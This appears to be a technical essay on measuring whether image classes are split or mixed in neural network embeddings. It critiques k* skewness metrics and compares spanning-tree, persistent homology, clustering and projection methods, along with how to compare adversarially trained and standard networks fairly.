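Accuracy gives some indication of whether real "fractured" classes are split or mixed, because a class split into clean pieces can still be classified perfectly, while one mixed with other classes usually can't. With ResNet-50 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, accuracy averaged 75% for the 935 "fractured" classes, 94% for the 56 "overlapped" ones and 97% for the 9 "clustered" ones. The order was the same for the ViT, at 74%, 88% and 94%. If "fractured" classes were mostly split into clean pieces, there would be no obvious reason for them to have the lowest accuracy.

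Results on damaged images support the same conclusion. Kotyan and colleagues cropped ImageNet images to a central square 20 pixels wide, enlarged the crops and passed them through the ResNet-50. Accuracy fell to 1.3%. All 1,000 classes were "fractured", and the mean k\* value was 0.02 (1/50), the lowest possible for classes of 50 images. Nearly every image had a nearest neighbour from another class. Kotyan and colleagues describe this as increasing fracture, but it looks the same as thorough mixing. Both descriptions fit at this extreme, since a completely mixed class could also count as 50 pieces of one image each.

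Still, low accuracy doesn't explain every case. ResNeXt-101 classified all 80 bicycle images correctly, yet the class was "fractured", with a skewness of 1.23. On average, an image's first neighbour from another class was about its 18th nearest. Such a class might be split into several pieces, or it might be one piece stretched along the boundary with another class.

### A ceiling that the published values exceed

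The skewness of $n$ numbers cannot be arbitrarily large. To find its ceiling, replace each k\* value by its standardized value $z_p = (k^*_p-\mu)/\sigma$. These average 0, their squares average 1, and the average of their cubes is $\gamma$. Call the largest of them $M$. For every sample,

$$(M - z_p)\Big(z_p + \frac{1}{M}\Big)^2 \ge 0,$$

because neither factor can be negative. Multiplying this out and averaging over the samples gives

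$$\gamma \le M - \frac{1}{M}.$$

$M$ has a limit of its own. The other $n-1$ standardized values must add up to $-M$, so their squares add up to at least $M^2/(n-1)$. All the squares together add up to $n$. Hence $M^2 + M^2/(n-1) \le n$, which means that $M$ is at most $\sqrt{n-1}$, and

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{n-1} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{n-2}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

A class reaches this ceiling when one sample has a high value and all the others share a lower one. The ceiling is 8.78 for 80 samples and 6.86 for 50.

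Kotyan and colleagues report higher values in their tables. For an early layer of ResNet-50, they give a skewness of 8.89 for both bicycles and cars, with 80 images per class, and an average of 7.00 over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 50 images per class. An average of 7.00 is impossible if no class can exceed 6.86, and the difference is too large to be due to rounding. The code behind the tables must therefore do something other than apply the printed formula to one k\* value per image.

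The two reported values, 8.89 and 7.00, equal $\sqrt{n-1}$ for $n = 80$ and $50$ images, which is the largest a single standardized value can be. The printed formula could also reach them if the lists had 82 and 52 values, two more than the number of images. The usual small-sample correction for skewness raises the maximum to $\sqrt{n}$, or 8.94 and 7.07, which would allow the reported values but not explain why they stop short of that maximum. The project page of Kotyan and colleagues describes the method but does not explain the values, so the cause remains unknown.

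The discrepancy may also affect values below the ceiling. For sixteen equally large, thoroughly mixed classes, the printed formula would give a skewness a little over 4. For pictures cropped to 20 pixels, which the network could barely classify, the reported values for six of sixteen equally large classes lie between 8.70 and 8.85. Under the printed formula, a class gets that close to the ceiling only if one sample's k\* is far higher than all the others. The toy results therefore hold for the printed formula, and the published code might label some arrangements differently.

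### Class size and the choice of images

The maximum possible skewness rises with class size, which is enough to make skewness hard to compare between classes of different sizes. A class of 50 samples can reach only 6.86, a class of 80 can reach 8.78, and a class of 1,000, the size of each class in the CIFAR-10 test set, can reach 31.6. An average skewness of 5 is therefore much closer to the limit for classes of 50 than for classes of 1,000.

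Adding images to a class can also change its label even when the underlying arrangement stays the same. Suppose foreign samples are scattered at random among the members of a class, one for every 100 members. With 10,000 members, the rank of the first foreign neighbour is distributed like the waiting time for a rare event, with a skewness of about 2, so the class is "fractured". With only 50 members, the class will probably contain no foreign sample. If it contains none and the other classes lie far away, every k\* value is 1 and the skewness is undefined. If one foreign sample sits in the middle, the class may well be "clustered", as with the row of 80.

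Dividing by the class size does not remove this problem. In an evenly mixed blob, the average rank of the first foreign neighbour is 2 however many samples the blob contains, so the mean k\* value is 0.04 for 50 samples per class and 0.002 for 1,000. The division does work for clean islands, because doubling the number of samples per class also doubles the number in each island.

The result also depends on the other classes in the test set. Kotyan and colleagues ran the same ResNet-50 on 16 broad categories, such as dog and truck, and on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Of the six broad categories they discuss, two were "fractured", two "overlapped" and two "clustered", whereas 93.5% of the ImageNet classes were "fractured". Neighbouring photographs of two dog breeds belong to the same class in the broad set but to different classes in ImageNet. The same vectors can therefore be more or less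 fractured depending on the classes used, so neither result is a general measure of the network's fracture.

### One score for a whole network

In their 2024 follow-up, which compares many networks at once, Kotyan and colleagues reduce the k\* distributions of all $C$ classes to a single number. They do so in two ways. The overall coefficient, which they call "true", is the skewness of the k\* values of all samples pooled together. The averaged coefficient, which they call "approximate", is the mean of the class skewnesses:

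$$\Gamma = \mathrm{skewness}\big(\text{all } k^*_p\big), \qquad \Gamma' = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\gamma_c.$$

They warn that the averaged coefficient is "not a true metric", because the skewness of a pooled set is not the average of the skewnesses of its parts. But they argue that the average converges to the overall coefficient as the number of classes grows, if the class values are independent.

That argument does not hold in general. More classes bring the averaged coefficient closer to the typical class skewness, but the overall coefficient also depends on how much the class means differ. Suppose that k\* values are spread symmetrically around 0.2 in three quarters of the classes and around 0.8 in the other quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each class. Every class has a skewness of zero, so the averaged coefficient is zero for any number of classes. The pooled values have a skewness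 of about 1.1 because most are low and a minority are high.

The follow-up's results also show a gap between the overall and averaged coefficients that persists even with 1,000 classes. On average across the ImageNet networks trained to resist bounded changes to each pixel, the overall coefficient was 2.59 and the averaged one was 1.21. Kotyan and colleagues attribute such gaps to high variation between classes. They recommend the averaged coefficient for comparing classes from different datasets, where unequal class sizes cause the most problems. The averaged coefficient also needs a rule for classes whose k\* values are all the same, because their skewness is undefined.

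### What ranks do well

Like the variance-based ratios, k\* values do not depend on the overall scale of the embeddings. Unlike NC1, they give a result for each class, so they show the difference between airplanes and bicycles in ResNet-50. They also do not require a projection to two dimensions.

Because the method needs only vectors and labels, Kotyan and colleagues could also use it on networks that classify the intent of a sentence or recognize a spoken command. "Fractured" classes were rarer in these networks than in image networks. A speech network had one among 36 commands, and each of four text networks had between 15 and 24 among 59 intents. The comparison with image networks is loose because the datasets have different numbers of samples per class.

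The results depend only moderately on the distance measure. With Euclidean distance, 935 ImageNet classes were "fractured" in the logit layer of ResNet-50. With three other distances, the count ranged from 901 to 949. Values for individual classes varied more. The skewness for bicycles was 2.60 with Euclidean distance, 1.29 with cosine distance, which compares only directions, and 0.74 with the largest difference in any one coordinate. The choice of layer affected the count more than the choice of distance did. In the penultimate layer, 837 classes were "fractured".

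Kotyan and colleagues describe the neighbourhood concept as independent of dimension. This is true in the narrow sense that a rank of 10 means the same in 64 dimensions as in 2,048, but extra dimensions can change which samples are nearest. In the earlier example with class A at 0 and 2, class B at 10 and 12 and 100 noisy dimensions, the noise adds about 200 to every squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 28. The nearest group of the other class is only 64 farther away in squared distance, so some samples from that class will rank ahead of many samples of the same class.

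### Other neighbour measures

A simpler measure is the share of a sample's nearest neighbours, such as the nearest five, that have the same label as the sample. In the toy classes with islands of at least ten samples, this share is 100%, however many islands there are. In the evenly mixed blob it is about 50%. In the row with one foreign sample in the middle it is 98.5%, because only six samples have the foreign one among their five nearest neighbours. The share therefore detects mixing and is barely affected by a single stray sample.

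The labels of the five nearest neighbours also help explain a low mean k\*. If nearly all of them match the point's own label, thorough mixing cannot be the cause. Either other classes lie between pieces of the class, or a few stray points from other classes lie inside it.

The soft nearest neighbour loss, which Frosst, Papernot and Hinton used in 2019 to study how classes mix inside networks, replaces the fixed number with weights that shrink with distance. For sample $p$ it is

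$$\ell_p = -\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq p,\;y_j=y_p} e^{-\|h_p-h_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{j\neq p} e^{-\|h_p-h_j\|^2/T}}.$$

The fraction is the probability of drawing a neighbour with the same label when nearer samples are more likely to be drawn. If it is close to 1, the loss is close to zero. At a small temperature $T$, only the very nearest samples have much weight, and raising $T$ gives distant samples more weight until they count almost as much as close ones.

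The choice of $T$ can change the result substantially. In the example with class A at 0, 1, 2 and 7 and class B at 5, when $T$ is 1, the loss is 21 for the isolated sample at 7 and almost zero for the sample at 2. When $T$ is 100, the losses are 0.38 and 0.29. Multiplying all embeddings by 10 has the same effect as dividing $T$ by 100, so comparing two networks requires a temperature suited to the scale of each network's embeddings.

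Fragmentation hardly affects the loss when the temperature $T$ is very low or very high. If $T$ is small compared with the squared gaps between islands, nearly all of each sample's weight comes from its own island, so eight clean islands give as low a loss as one cluster. If $T$ is very large, the loss depends only on the class's share of all the samples.

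## Counting the separate pieces of a class

The direct way to measure fragmentation is to count the pieces. Two samples of the class are linked if they are no farther apart than a chosen maximum distance, and each connected group counts as a piece. Two samples in the same piece can be far apart, as long as a chain of short links connects them. A long row, a ring and a crescent therefore each count as one piece.

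The count depends on the maximum link length, or cut-off. Suppose a class has six samples at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 on a line.

| Cut-off | Pieces | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 6 | every sample alone |
| From 1 up to 8 | 2 | 0, 1, 2 and 10, 11, 12 |
| 8 or more | 1 | all six together |

A short enough cut-off splits any class into single samples, and a long enough one joins the class into one piece, so a count means little without its cut-off. Two is a reasonable count here because it holds over a wide range of cut-offs.

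### The minimum spanning tree and persistent homology

The minimum spanning tree gives the count at every cut-off, so there is no need to try them one by one. A spanning tree connects all $n$ samples with $n-1$ links and no loops, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm builds it by going through all pairs of samples from the closest to the farthest and keeping a link only if it joins two groups that aren't yet connected. In the example, it keeps the four links of length 1, skips the links from 0 to 2 and from 10 to 12 because they would close loops, and then keeps the link of length 8 from 2 to 10. From left to right, the links have lengths 1, 1, 8, 1 and 1.

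The number of pieces at cut-off $\varepsilon$ is then

$$\text{pieces}(\varepsilon) = 1 + \text{number of tree links longer than } \varepsilon.$$

This works because the tree contains a long link only where no chain of shorter links connects the same samples. As *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) explains, if links up to some length are enough to connect all the samples, Kruskal's algorithm completes the tree without a longer one. The same argument applies to each piece separately.

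Zero-dimensional persistent homology gives the same information in another form. Persistent homology tracks how pieces, loops and voids appear and disappear as the cut-off grows, and the zero-dimensional part tracks the pieces. Every sample starts as its own piece at cut-off zero. When two pieces merge, one of them ends, and the cut-off at which it ends is the length of its bar. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) proves that $n$ distinct points give $n$ bars, one infinite and the others equal in length to the links of the minimum spanning tree. The six samples give four bars of length 1, one of length 8 and one infinite bar.

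Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, note that computing only these bars amounts to single-linkage clustering, an older method that repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Papers that use any of the three names therefore count pieces in the same way, though their units may differ. Some versions grow a ball around each point and record its radius, which halves the length of every bar, as *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) points out.

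When we compare networks, the cut-off has to scale with the embeddings, because doubling every embedding doubles every link. One option is three times the median tree link. For the six samples, this gives a cut-off of 3 and two pieces. In the first table of arrangements, the same rule counts the tidy row (five links of length 2) as one piece and the split row (links of 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1) as two. The factor of three is arbitrary, so a result should hold for a range of factors.

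A few unusual samples can raise or lower the count. An outlier at 30 adds a link of length 18 and becomes a third piece with one member. Stray samples at 4, 6 and 8 replace the link of length 8 with four links of length 2, so the class becomes one piece. A minimum piece size, such as 5% of the class, removes outliers from the count but does not prevent stray samples from joining two pieces.

### Neighbour graphs without cross-class links

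Another method replaces the cut-off with a number of neighbours, $k$:

1. Link two samples, whatever their classes, if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours.
2. Delete every link between samples of different classes.
3. Count the connected groups that remain in each class.

*EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025) describes the linking rule in the first step as more common in practice than a fixed cut-off, although a fixed cut-off is easier to analyse. The advantage of that rule here is that it adapts to density, giving samples in a sparse region as many links as samples in a dense one.

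The count also depends on the other classes. If the six samples are alone, they form two pieces for $k = 1$ or 2. At $k = 3$, every sample's third neighbour is in the other group, so the class becomes one piece. If three samples of another class are added at 5, 6 and 7, they become every sample's third, fourth and fifth nearest neighbours. The second step deletes those links, so the class stays in two pieces up to $k = 5$. The method is therefore more sensitive to a gap that another class fills than to an empty one.

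Deleting cross-class links can make overlap between classes look like fragmentation. If ten classes are evenly mixed in a single blob, about 59% of samples have no member of their own class among their five nearest neighbours. Deleting the links then leaves each class in many small pieces, although no class has a gap. A small $k$ can also break up an unmixed class by chance.

With a large $k$, the main danger is that a single stray link merges two real pieces. Saidi and colleagues find connections between separate components in almost all real data. Damrich and colleagues added ten random links to a neighbour graph of 1,000 points on a noisy circle. This badly distorted the shortest-path distances through the graph, but hardly changed a distance based on random walks, which depends on all the routes between two points. A count based on random-walk distances would be less sensitive to stray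 links, but it would again need a cut-off.

### Density-based clustering

Density-based clustering deals with thin bridges by linking only samples in crowded places. DBSCAN, the best-known version, takes a radius and a minimum number of samples, and counts a sample as a core sample if at least that many samples lie within the radius. It links core samples that are within the radius of each other, and each connected group becomes a cluster. Other samples join a cluster if one of its core samples is within the radius, and the rest count as noise. Three stray samples in a line between two groups of thirty will usually not merge the groups, because the middle sample has too few neighbours to be a core sample.

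A single radius doesn't suit a class whose pieces have different densities. For example, three groups might lie at 0, 1, 2, at 6, 7, 8 and at 20, 25, 30. Linking the last group requires a radius of at least 5, but any radius of 4 or more merges the first two, so no radius gives three groups. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) notes this weakness and recommends HDBSCAN, which handles varying densities but needs more computation. HDBSCAN adjusts the distances so that samples in sparse regions are farther from everything else, builds a minimum spanning tree from the adjusted distances, and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of cut-offs.

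HDBSCAN still needs a minimum cluster size, and both methods can label a large share of a class as noise. The number of clusters may therefore drop only because more samples were labeled as noise, so the count has to be reported with the share of noise.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes a class as a sum of $K$ bell-shaped clouds, each with its own mean, covariance matrix and share of the samples. For each $K$, an algorithm looks for the clouds that make the observed samples most likely. The likelihood almost always rises with $K$, so choosing $K$ requires a penalty. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

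$$\mathrm{BIC} = m \ln n - 2 \ln L,$$

where $m$ is the number of adjustable parameters, $n$ the number of samples and $L$ the likelihood. The lowest value wins. For the six samples, one cloud has two parameters and a BIC of 40.1, while two clouds have five parameters and a BIC of 31.9, so the criterion prefers two. Three clouds could reach an infinite likelihood by shrinking one of them onto a single sample, so software has to set a minimum variance.

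The penalty is much larger in a real embedding space. A cloud in 64 dimensions has 64 numbers in its mean, 2,080 in its covariance matrix and one for its share. With 1,000 samples, adding a cloud improves BIC only if it raises $2\ln L$ by more than about 14.8 per sample. The second cloud in the small example raised it by only 2.3 per sample, even though the gap was obvious. A single cloud could therefore easily have the better BIC even when the class is in two clear pieces. Simpler covariance matrices reduce the penalty, but then a slanted piece may need several clouds. A curved piece may need several with any covariance matrix, so the number of clouds is not necessarily the number of pieces.

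Clustering methods can also miss small pieces of a class. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, tried k-means and Gaussian mixtures on network embeddings and found that both often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. They judged this by looking at plots rather than by measuring an error rate.

### Comparing the count with a class in one piece

Samples from a single Gaussian cloud can look fragmented when there are few of them and many dimensions. For example, 80 samples from a round cloud in 64 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, are 11.3 apart on average, and the closest of the 3,160 pairs is usually about 8 apart. Linking samples less than 9 apart connects only about 30 pairs, which leaves at least about 50 separate pieces. In two dimensions, a cut-off at the same fraction of the average distance would link about 39% of pairs, which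 is enough to join almost every sample.

Damrich and colleagues show how noise can hide a shape in the same way. They placed a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each dimension. The noise adds 6.25 to the average squared distance between two points, while the largest squared distance on the circle itself is 4. Persistent homology with ordinary distances could then fail to detect the loop. They tested loops and voids rather than separate pieces, but counting pieces depends on the same distances.

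A count therefore needs a comparison with data known to be in one piece. This null test has four steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the class.
2. Draw the same number of samples from a single bell-shaped cloud with that mean and covariance matrix.
3. Count the pieces in these samples by the same rule.
4. Repeat this many times and see how often the count is at least as high as in the real class.

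If 12 of 999 artificial classes have at least as many pieces as the real class, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The artificial classes are as elongated as the real one, so a class doesn't fail the test just because it is elongated. The test can therefore detect splits that the variance measures miss.

A class can have a higher count than the artificial classes without containing a gap. Many networks replace negative values in their embeddings with zero, so a class can be lopsided or have long tails without being split, and its outliers may raise the count. The comparison can also be unfair when classes are small. The 50 embeddings of an ImageNet class vary along at most 49 directions, although the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, so the artificial samples are confined to those 49 as well. If the real class is spread over many more directions, the distances between its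 embeddings vary less than those between the artificial samples. Reducing both sets to the same few principal components helps, but it misses any split along the discarded directions.

### Classes with known subgroups

A split is more convincing if its pieces also correspond to a difference between the images. Sohoni and colleagues tested this by training networks on broad labels and withholding finer ones. They reduced the penultimate-layer embeddings with UMAP and clustered each broad class separately. They used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, then searched for small clusters that this number had missed.

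One of their datasets was a version of MNIST with 95% of the eights removed, in which the network had to separate digits below 5 from the rest. The others contained birds on land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds), skin lesions (ISIC) and faces labelled as blond or not blond (CelebA). The table gives the share of training runs in which at least one cluster reached both the stated precision and recall. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that falls in the cluster.

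| Subgroup | Share of its broad class | Runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eights among digits 5 to 9 | 1.2% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Water birds on land | 5% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Benign lesions without a coloured patch | 48% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Benign lesions that required a biopsy | 23% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Blond men | 6% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.88 |

The clusters carry information about the subgroups but rarely match them. A cluster can contain 88% of the blond men and still consist mostly of women. The choice of embedding matters a great deal. Precision for blond men rose to 0.93 when Sohoni and colleagues used embeddings from a separate network trained on a much larger dataset.

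Recall is low for lesions without a coloured patch because they often split into further clusters. In 70% of runs, at least 77% of the images in one cluster had required a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in each of the others. The network was not given labels for this difference. Sohoni and colleagues argue that some separation must exist whenever a network does worse on one subgroup than on another, because its prediction depends only on the embedding. But a network can do worse on one subgroup even when there is no gap between the two.

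Yang and colleagues have better evidence of separate pieces, because distances in the full embedding space also supported the split in their merged classes. In their other experiments, the two halves of a merged class separated in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100's 20 official broad classes, each made of five related categories, the classes split only partly. For example, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed but lay apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Classes made of five random categories split much more clearly. So a class is more likely to split if its label covers images that look very different.

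The clustering also depends on the stage of training. When Yang and colleagues randomly divided each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, the embeddings moved towards ten clusters early in training, one per original class, and the twenty labels dominated only later. In the merged classes, the original grouping also appeared before the effect of the labels. They also proved that, in a simplified network with one hidden layer, two groups of inputs with the same label can form separate clusters.

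Standard training can already leave a class in several pieces, so finding several pieces in an adversarially trained network doesn't show that adversarial training split the class.

### Why t-SNE and UMAP can invent or hide pieces

Sohoni and colleagues clustered UMAP coordinates, and Yang and colleagues ran k-means on t-SNE coordinates. UMAP and t-SNE can both create or remove gaps, so neither is a safe basis for counting the pieces of a class.

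For each sample $i$, t-SNE divides a total weight of 1 among all other samples:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{l\neq i} e^{-\|h_i-h_l\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

t-SNE chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each sample so that every sample has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then moves points in the plane until the weights between them match the weights between the original samples as closely as possible.

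If every squared distance grows by the same constant, the numerator and denominator of each weight shrink by the same factor, so the weights don't change. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this fact to show that the same picture can come from data with clear clusters or from data with almost none. If we add 10,000 to every squared distance between the six samples, the distances all lie between 100.0 and 100.7, and the longest tree link is only 0.3% longer than the others. Yet t-SNE can produce the same pictures as before, including ones with two clear groups.

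Some of these pictures show real structure. Noise in many dimensions also adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE ignores this shared amount, so it can reveal groups that a count based on raw distances misses. Linderman and Steinerberger proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017) that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. Inferring the original structure from a picture is harder, because small changes in the data can change the picture greatly. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the distances by 1% or less, and got strikingly different pictures.

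t-SNE can also hide real clusters. In one experiment, it correctly showed 400 points from two bell-shaped distributions in 2,000 dimensions as two groups. Adding a single point at the overall mean hid the groups, because that point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point, but several could still change the clusters. t-SNE can hide distant samples too. Among 5,050 financial transactions, it mixed 50 fraudulent ones into the rest, while principal component analysis (PCA) kept most of them apart. It could hide a small, remote piece of a class in the same way.

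UMAP also starts from nearest neighbours and adjusts for local density, and Saidi and colleagues cite several studies in which both methods broke up connected regions. *ScaleMAP* (2026) gives an example in which UMAP compressed a thin line of points joining two groups so strongly that a viewer could easily miss the connection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), clustering the activations of a radio receiver network gave 1,176 clusters after UMAP and 139 without it. The 139 were easier to relate to the radio signal, and the paper suggests that UMAP may have split connected regions. The two results also left different numbers of samples unclustered, so the counts are not strictly comparable.

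Repeating the projection only partly checks whether its clusters are real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that clusters changed from run to run on some datasets, while on others the projections were extremely stable even though they fitted noise. The same caution applies to Ismalej and colleagues' 2026 comparison of robust and standard MNIST networks, because they took their main measurements in three-dimensional coordinates from M-PHATE, another non-linear projection.

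PCA has a different weakness, because it projects the data onto a few straight axes and loses any gap that lies along other directions. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) accordingly describes PCA as less suitable than t-SNE or UMAP for finding clusters, but warns against interpreting the distances between clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots. PCA can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two groups that are 5 apart in a PCA plot are at least 5 apart in the full space. However, noise in the other directions may make the links inside each group just as long. In *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019), one labelled class appeared as two dense regions in the t-SNE plot but as three regions, one large and two smaller, in the PCA plot.

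These differences explain why Kotyan and colleagues got conflicting pictures of the ResNet-50 logits. t-SNE and UMAP tend to produce tight clusters whenever neighbours mostly share a label, however narrow the gaps. The overlap in the PCA plot is unsurprising because the means of the 16 broad classes can differ along 15 directions and the plot keeps only two. Isomap also showed overlap, but it relies on shortest paths through a neighbour graph, so a few stray links between classes can pull them together. All four pictures are compatible with classes in one piece or in several. Kotyan and colleagues used k\* values to settle the matter, but the toy classes showed that pieces cannot be counted from those values either. Counting them would require running one of the methods above on the logits themselves, along with the null test.

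## Comparing two networks fairly

Even a reliable count of pieces can be misleading if the two networks differ in more than adversarial training. Published robust and standard networks usually differ in accuracy and training recipe, and often in architecture, and each of these can change how fragmented the classes look. The choice of layer, images and distance function can also change this.

### Clean accuracy

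Misclassified images often sit among images of another class. They lower the k\* values of nearby images, and a group of them can be counted as an extra piece of their own class. Anything that lowers accuracy can therefore make classes look more fragmented.

Adversarially trained networks are much less accurate on clean images than standard ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained networks with standard ones. With architectures matched as closely as possible, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, both at a per-pixel bound of 8/255, and by 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The gap can be larger for a single pair. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) lists a standard ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy on ImageNet and a robust one with 58%, although its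 attack limited the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel.

One result from Kotyan and colleagues shows the same pattern without adversarial training. They examined a ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images, in which a random painting style replaces the original texture. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 60%, compared with 76% for the usual ResNet-50. It had 994 "fractured" classes, compared with the usual network's 935, and its mean k\* was 0.06, compared with 0.12. A third ResNet-50, trained on both kinds of image, had 75% accuracy and 939 "fractured" classes.

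Researchers can compare networks at equal clean accuracy. If a robust network reaches 85% and a standard network reaches 95%, they can compare the robust network with a checkpoint of the standard one saved when its accuracy was 85%. But that checkpoint comes from early in training, when the class clusters are still loose, so the two networks now differ in training time. A useful second control is a standard network trained to the end on fewer images, so that its final accuracy is also 85%.

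Matching on accuracy can also remove some of the effect under study, because adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, and it may do so partly by splitting classes. A study therefore needs both the comparison of fully trained networks, which measures the total effect, and the matched comparison, which measures what remains at equal accuracy.

### Architecture and training recipe

Standard networks already differ widely from one another. Kotyan and colleagues report these results for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, all from networks with standard training:

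| Network | Clean accuracy | "Fractured" | "Overlapped" | "Clustered" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 935 | 56 | 9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.6% | 865 | 104 | 31 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 840 | 105 | 55 |
| ViT | 81.1% | 604 | 153 | 243 |
| ViT-B, from the comparison with robust networks | 75.5% | 652 | 149 | 199 |

The ViT-B in the last row is slightly less accurate than the ResNet-50 but has 283 fewer "fractured" classes, so accuracy cannot explain all of the differences in these counts. The cause could be the architecture or the training recipe, since the published networks differ in both.

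Other evidence suggests that architecture affects structure within classes. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, trained networks on broad ImageNet categories, then clustered the embeddings within each one to try to recover its narrower categories. This worked less well for ViTs than for ResNets of similar performance. The ViT classes may have had fewer separate pieces, or pieces that matched the narrower categories less closely.

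The training recipe affects class separation even when accuracy hardly changes. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50s with each of nine loss functions and regularizers. Average ImageNet accuracy ranged only from 77.0% to 77.9%, but the separation between classes in the penultimate layer varied widely. The networks diverged only in the last third of their layers, where studies of class clusters take their measurements.

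Label smoothing, a common example, slightly lowers the target probability of the correct class and spreads the difference over all classes. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that it makes class clusters much tighter, and *Label Smoothing++* (2025) reports the same from t-SNE plots of clothing images. If only the standard network used label smoothing, the looser clusters of the robust network could look like an effect of adversarial training.

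The safest approach is to train both networks with the same code and change only the attack bound. When the bound is zero, the perturbed image is the same as the clean one, so Mądry's method becomes standard training and the KL term in TRADES is zero. Publicly available networks can rarely be matched this closely. Bunzel found standard counterparts for 184 of the 186 robust networks, but 94 of those counterparts had only a related architecture. For example, one 70-layer network had to be compared with a 40-layer network half as wide.

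### Layer

In the standard ResNet-50 of Kotyan and colleagues, 998 classes were "fractured" in the last convolutional layer, 837 after average pooling and 935 in the logit layer. The convolutional layer records where in the picture each feature occurs, so two similar dogs in different corners can have very different vectors. Average pooling, which produces the penultimate layer, removes this difference by averaging each feature over all positions. The logit layer then maps these 2,048 averages to 1,000 scores. This discards at least 1,048 directions and stretches or shrinks the others.

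The last step alone adds 98 "fractured" classes, more than twice the 40-class difference between the robust and standard ResNet-50 in the same study. This count overstates the change, because the mean k\* only falls from 0.13 to 0.12. The classes also don't all change in the same direction. For the broad class of dogs, skewness falls from 4.98 after average pooling to 2.88 in the logit layer.

Results from methods that track pieces also depend on the layer. *HOLE* (2025) applied persistent homology to a ViT on CIFAR-10 and found that the classes merged quickly into one component at layer 9 but stayed apart longer at layer 11. It also found that classes merged earlier in a ResNet-50 than in the ViT. But it used ResNet-50 vectors from before average pooling, so the choice of layer may explain part of that difference.

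Researchers should take both sets of embeddings from the penultimate layer and report the logit layer separately. This comparison is fair only between networks with the same architecture. Nguyen and Kornblith found that the type of normalization affects which layers cluster best.

### Training images, held-out images and perturbed images

Held-out images allow a fairer comparison because neither network has trained on them. Training directly pulls the embeddings of training images together, but it does so for held-out images only as far as the network generalizes. Comparing one network's training images with the other's test images would mix this difference with the effect of adversarial training. Using training images for both networks isn't quite fair either, because Mądry's method trains only on perturbed images. The robust network may never have trained on the clean versions, which the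 standard network has trained on many times.

The main comparison should use the same unmodified images for both networks. Using perturbed images would measure how each network responds to an attack, which is a separate question, and the images themselves would differ because the attack follows each network's own gradients. When Kotyan and colleagues attacked the standard ResNet-50 with a bound of 4/255, accuracy fell to zero and the number of "fractured" classes rose from 935 to 986. Stronger attacks did not always make a class look more fragmented. The skewness for cars was 1.22 at 2/255 ("fractured") but −0.30 at 8/255 ("overlapped"). The stronger attack may have pushed most of the cars into the same wrong region, where they were neighbours again.

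### Samples per class and number of classes

With few samples, gaps that arise by chance are hard to tell from real ones, and adding samples helps only slowly when there are many dimensions. The typical distance between nearest neighbours shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ the number of dimensions. Halving that distance takes 4 times as many samples in two dimensions but 1,024 times as many in ten. Using the same images for both networks keeps $n$ equal. If researchers drop the images that either network misclassifies, they have to drop them for both.

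The number of classes affects measures based on neighbours from other classes. A CIFAR-10 test image has 999 others of its own class and 9,000 from other classes around it, while an ImageNet validation image has 49 of its own class and 49,950 from others. But more classes do not always mean a larger share of "fractured" ones. In their 2024 follow-up, Kotyan and colleagues found that networks trained to resist bounded changes to each pixel had on average 94 "fractured" classes out of 100 on CIFAR-100 and 760 out of 1,000 on ImageNet. The networks, images and class sizes all differ between the two datasets, so the effect of the number of classes can't be isolated. Comparisons should stay within one dataset and one set of labels.

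### Distance function, concentration and hubs

Unlike cosine distance, Euclidean distance depends on the length of each embedding. If adversarial training makes lengths vary more within a class, the class spreads out by Euclidean distance but not by cosine distance. The choice of distance had a moderate effect on the k\* labels of the standard ResNet-50, but it could matter more for a robust network.

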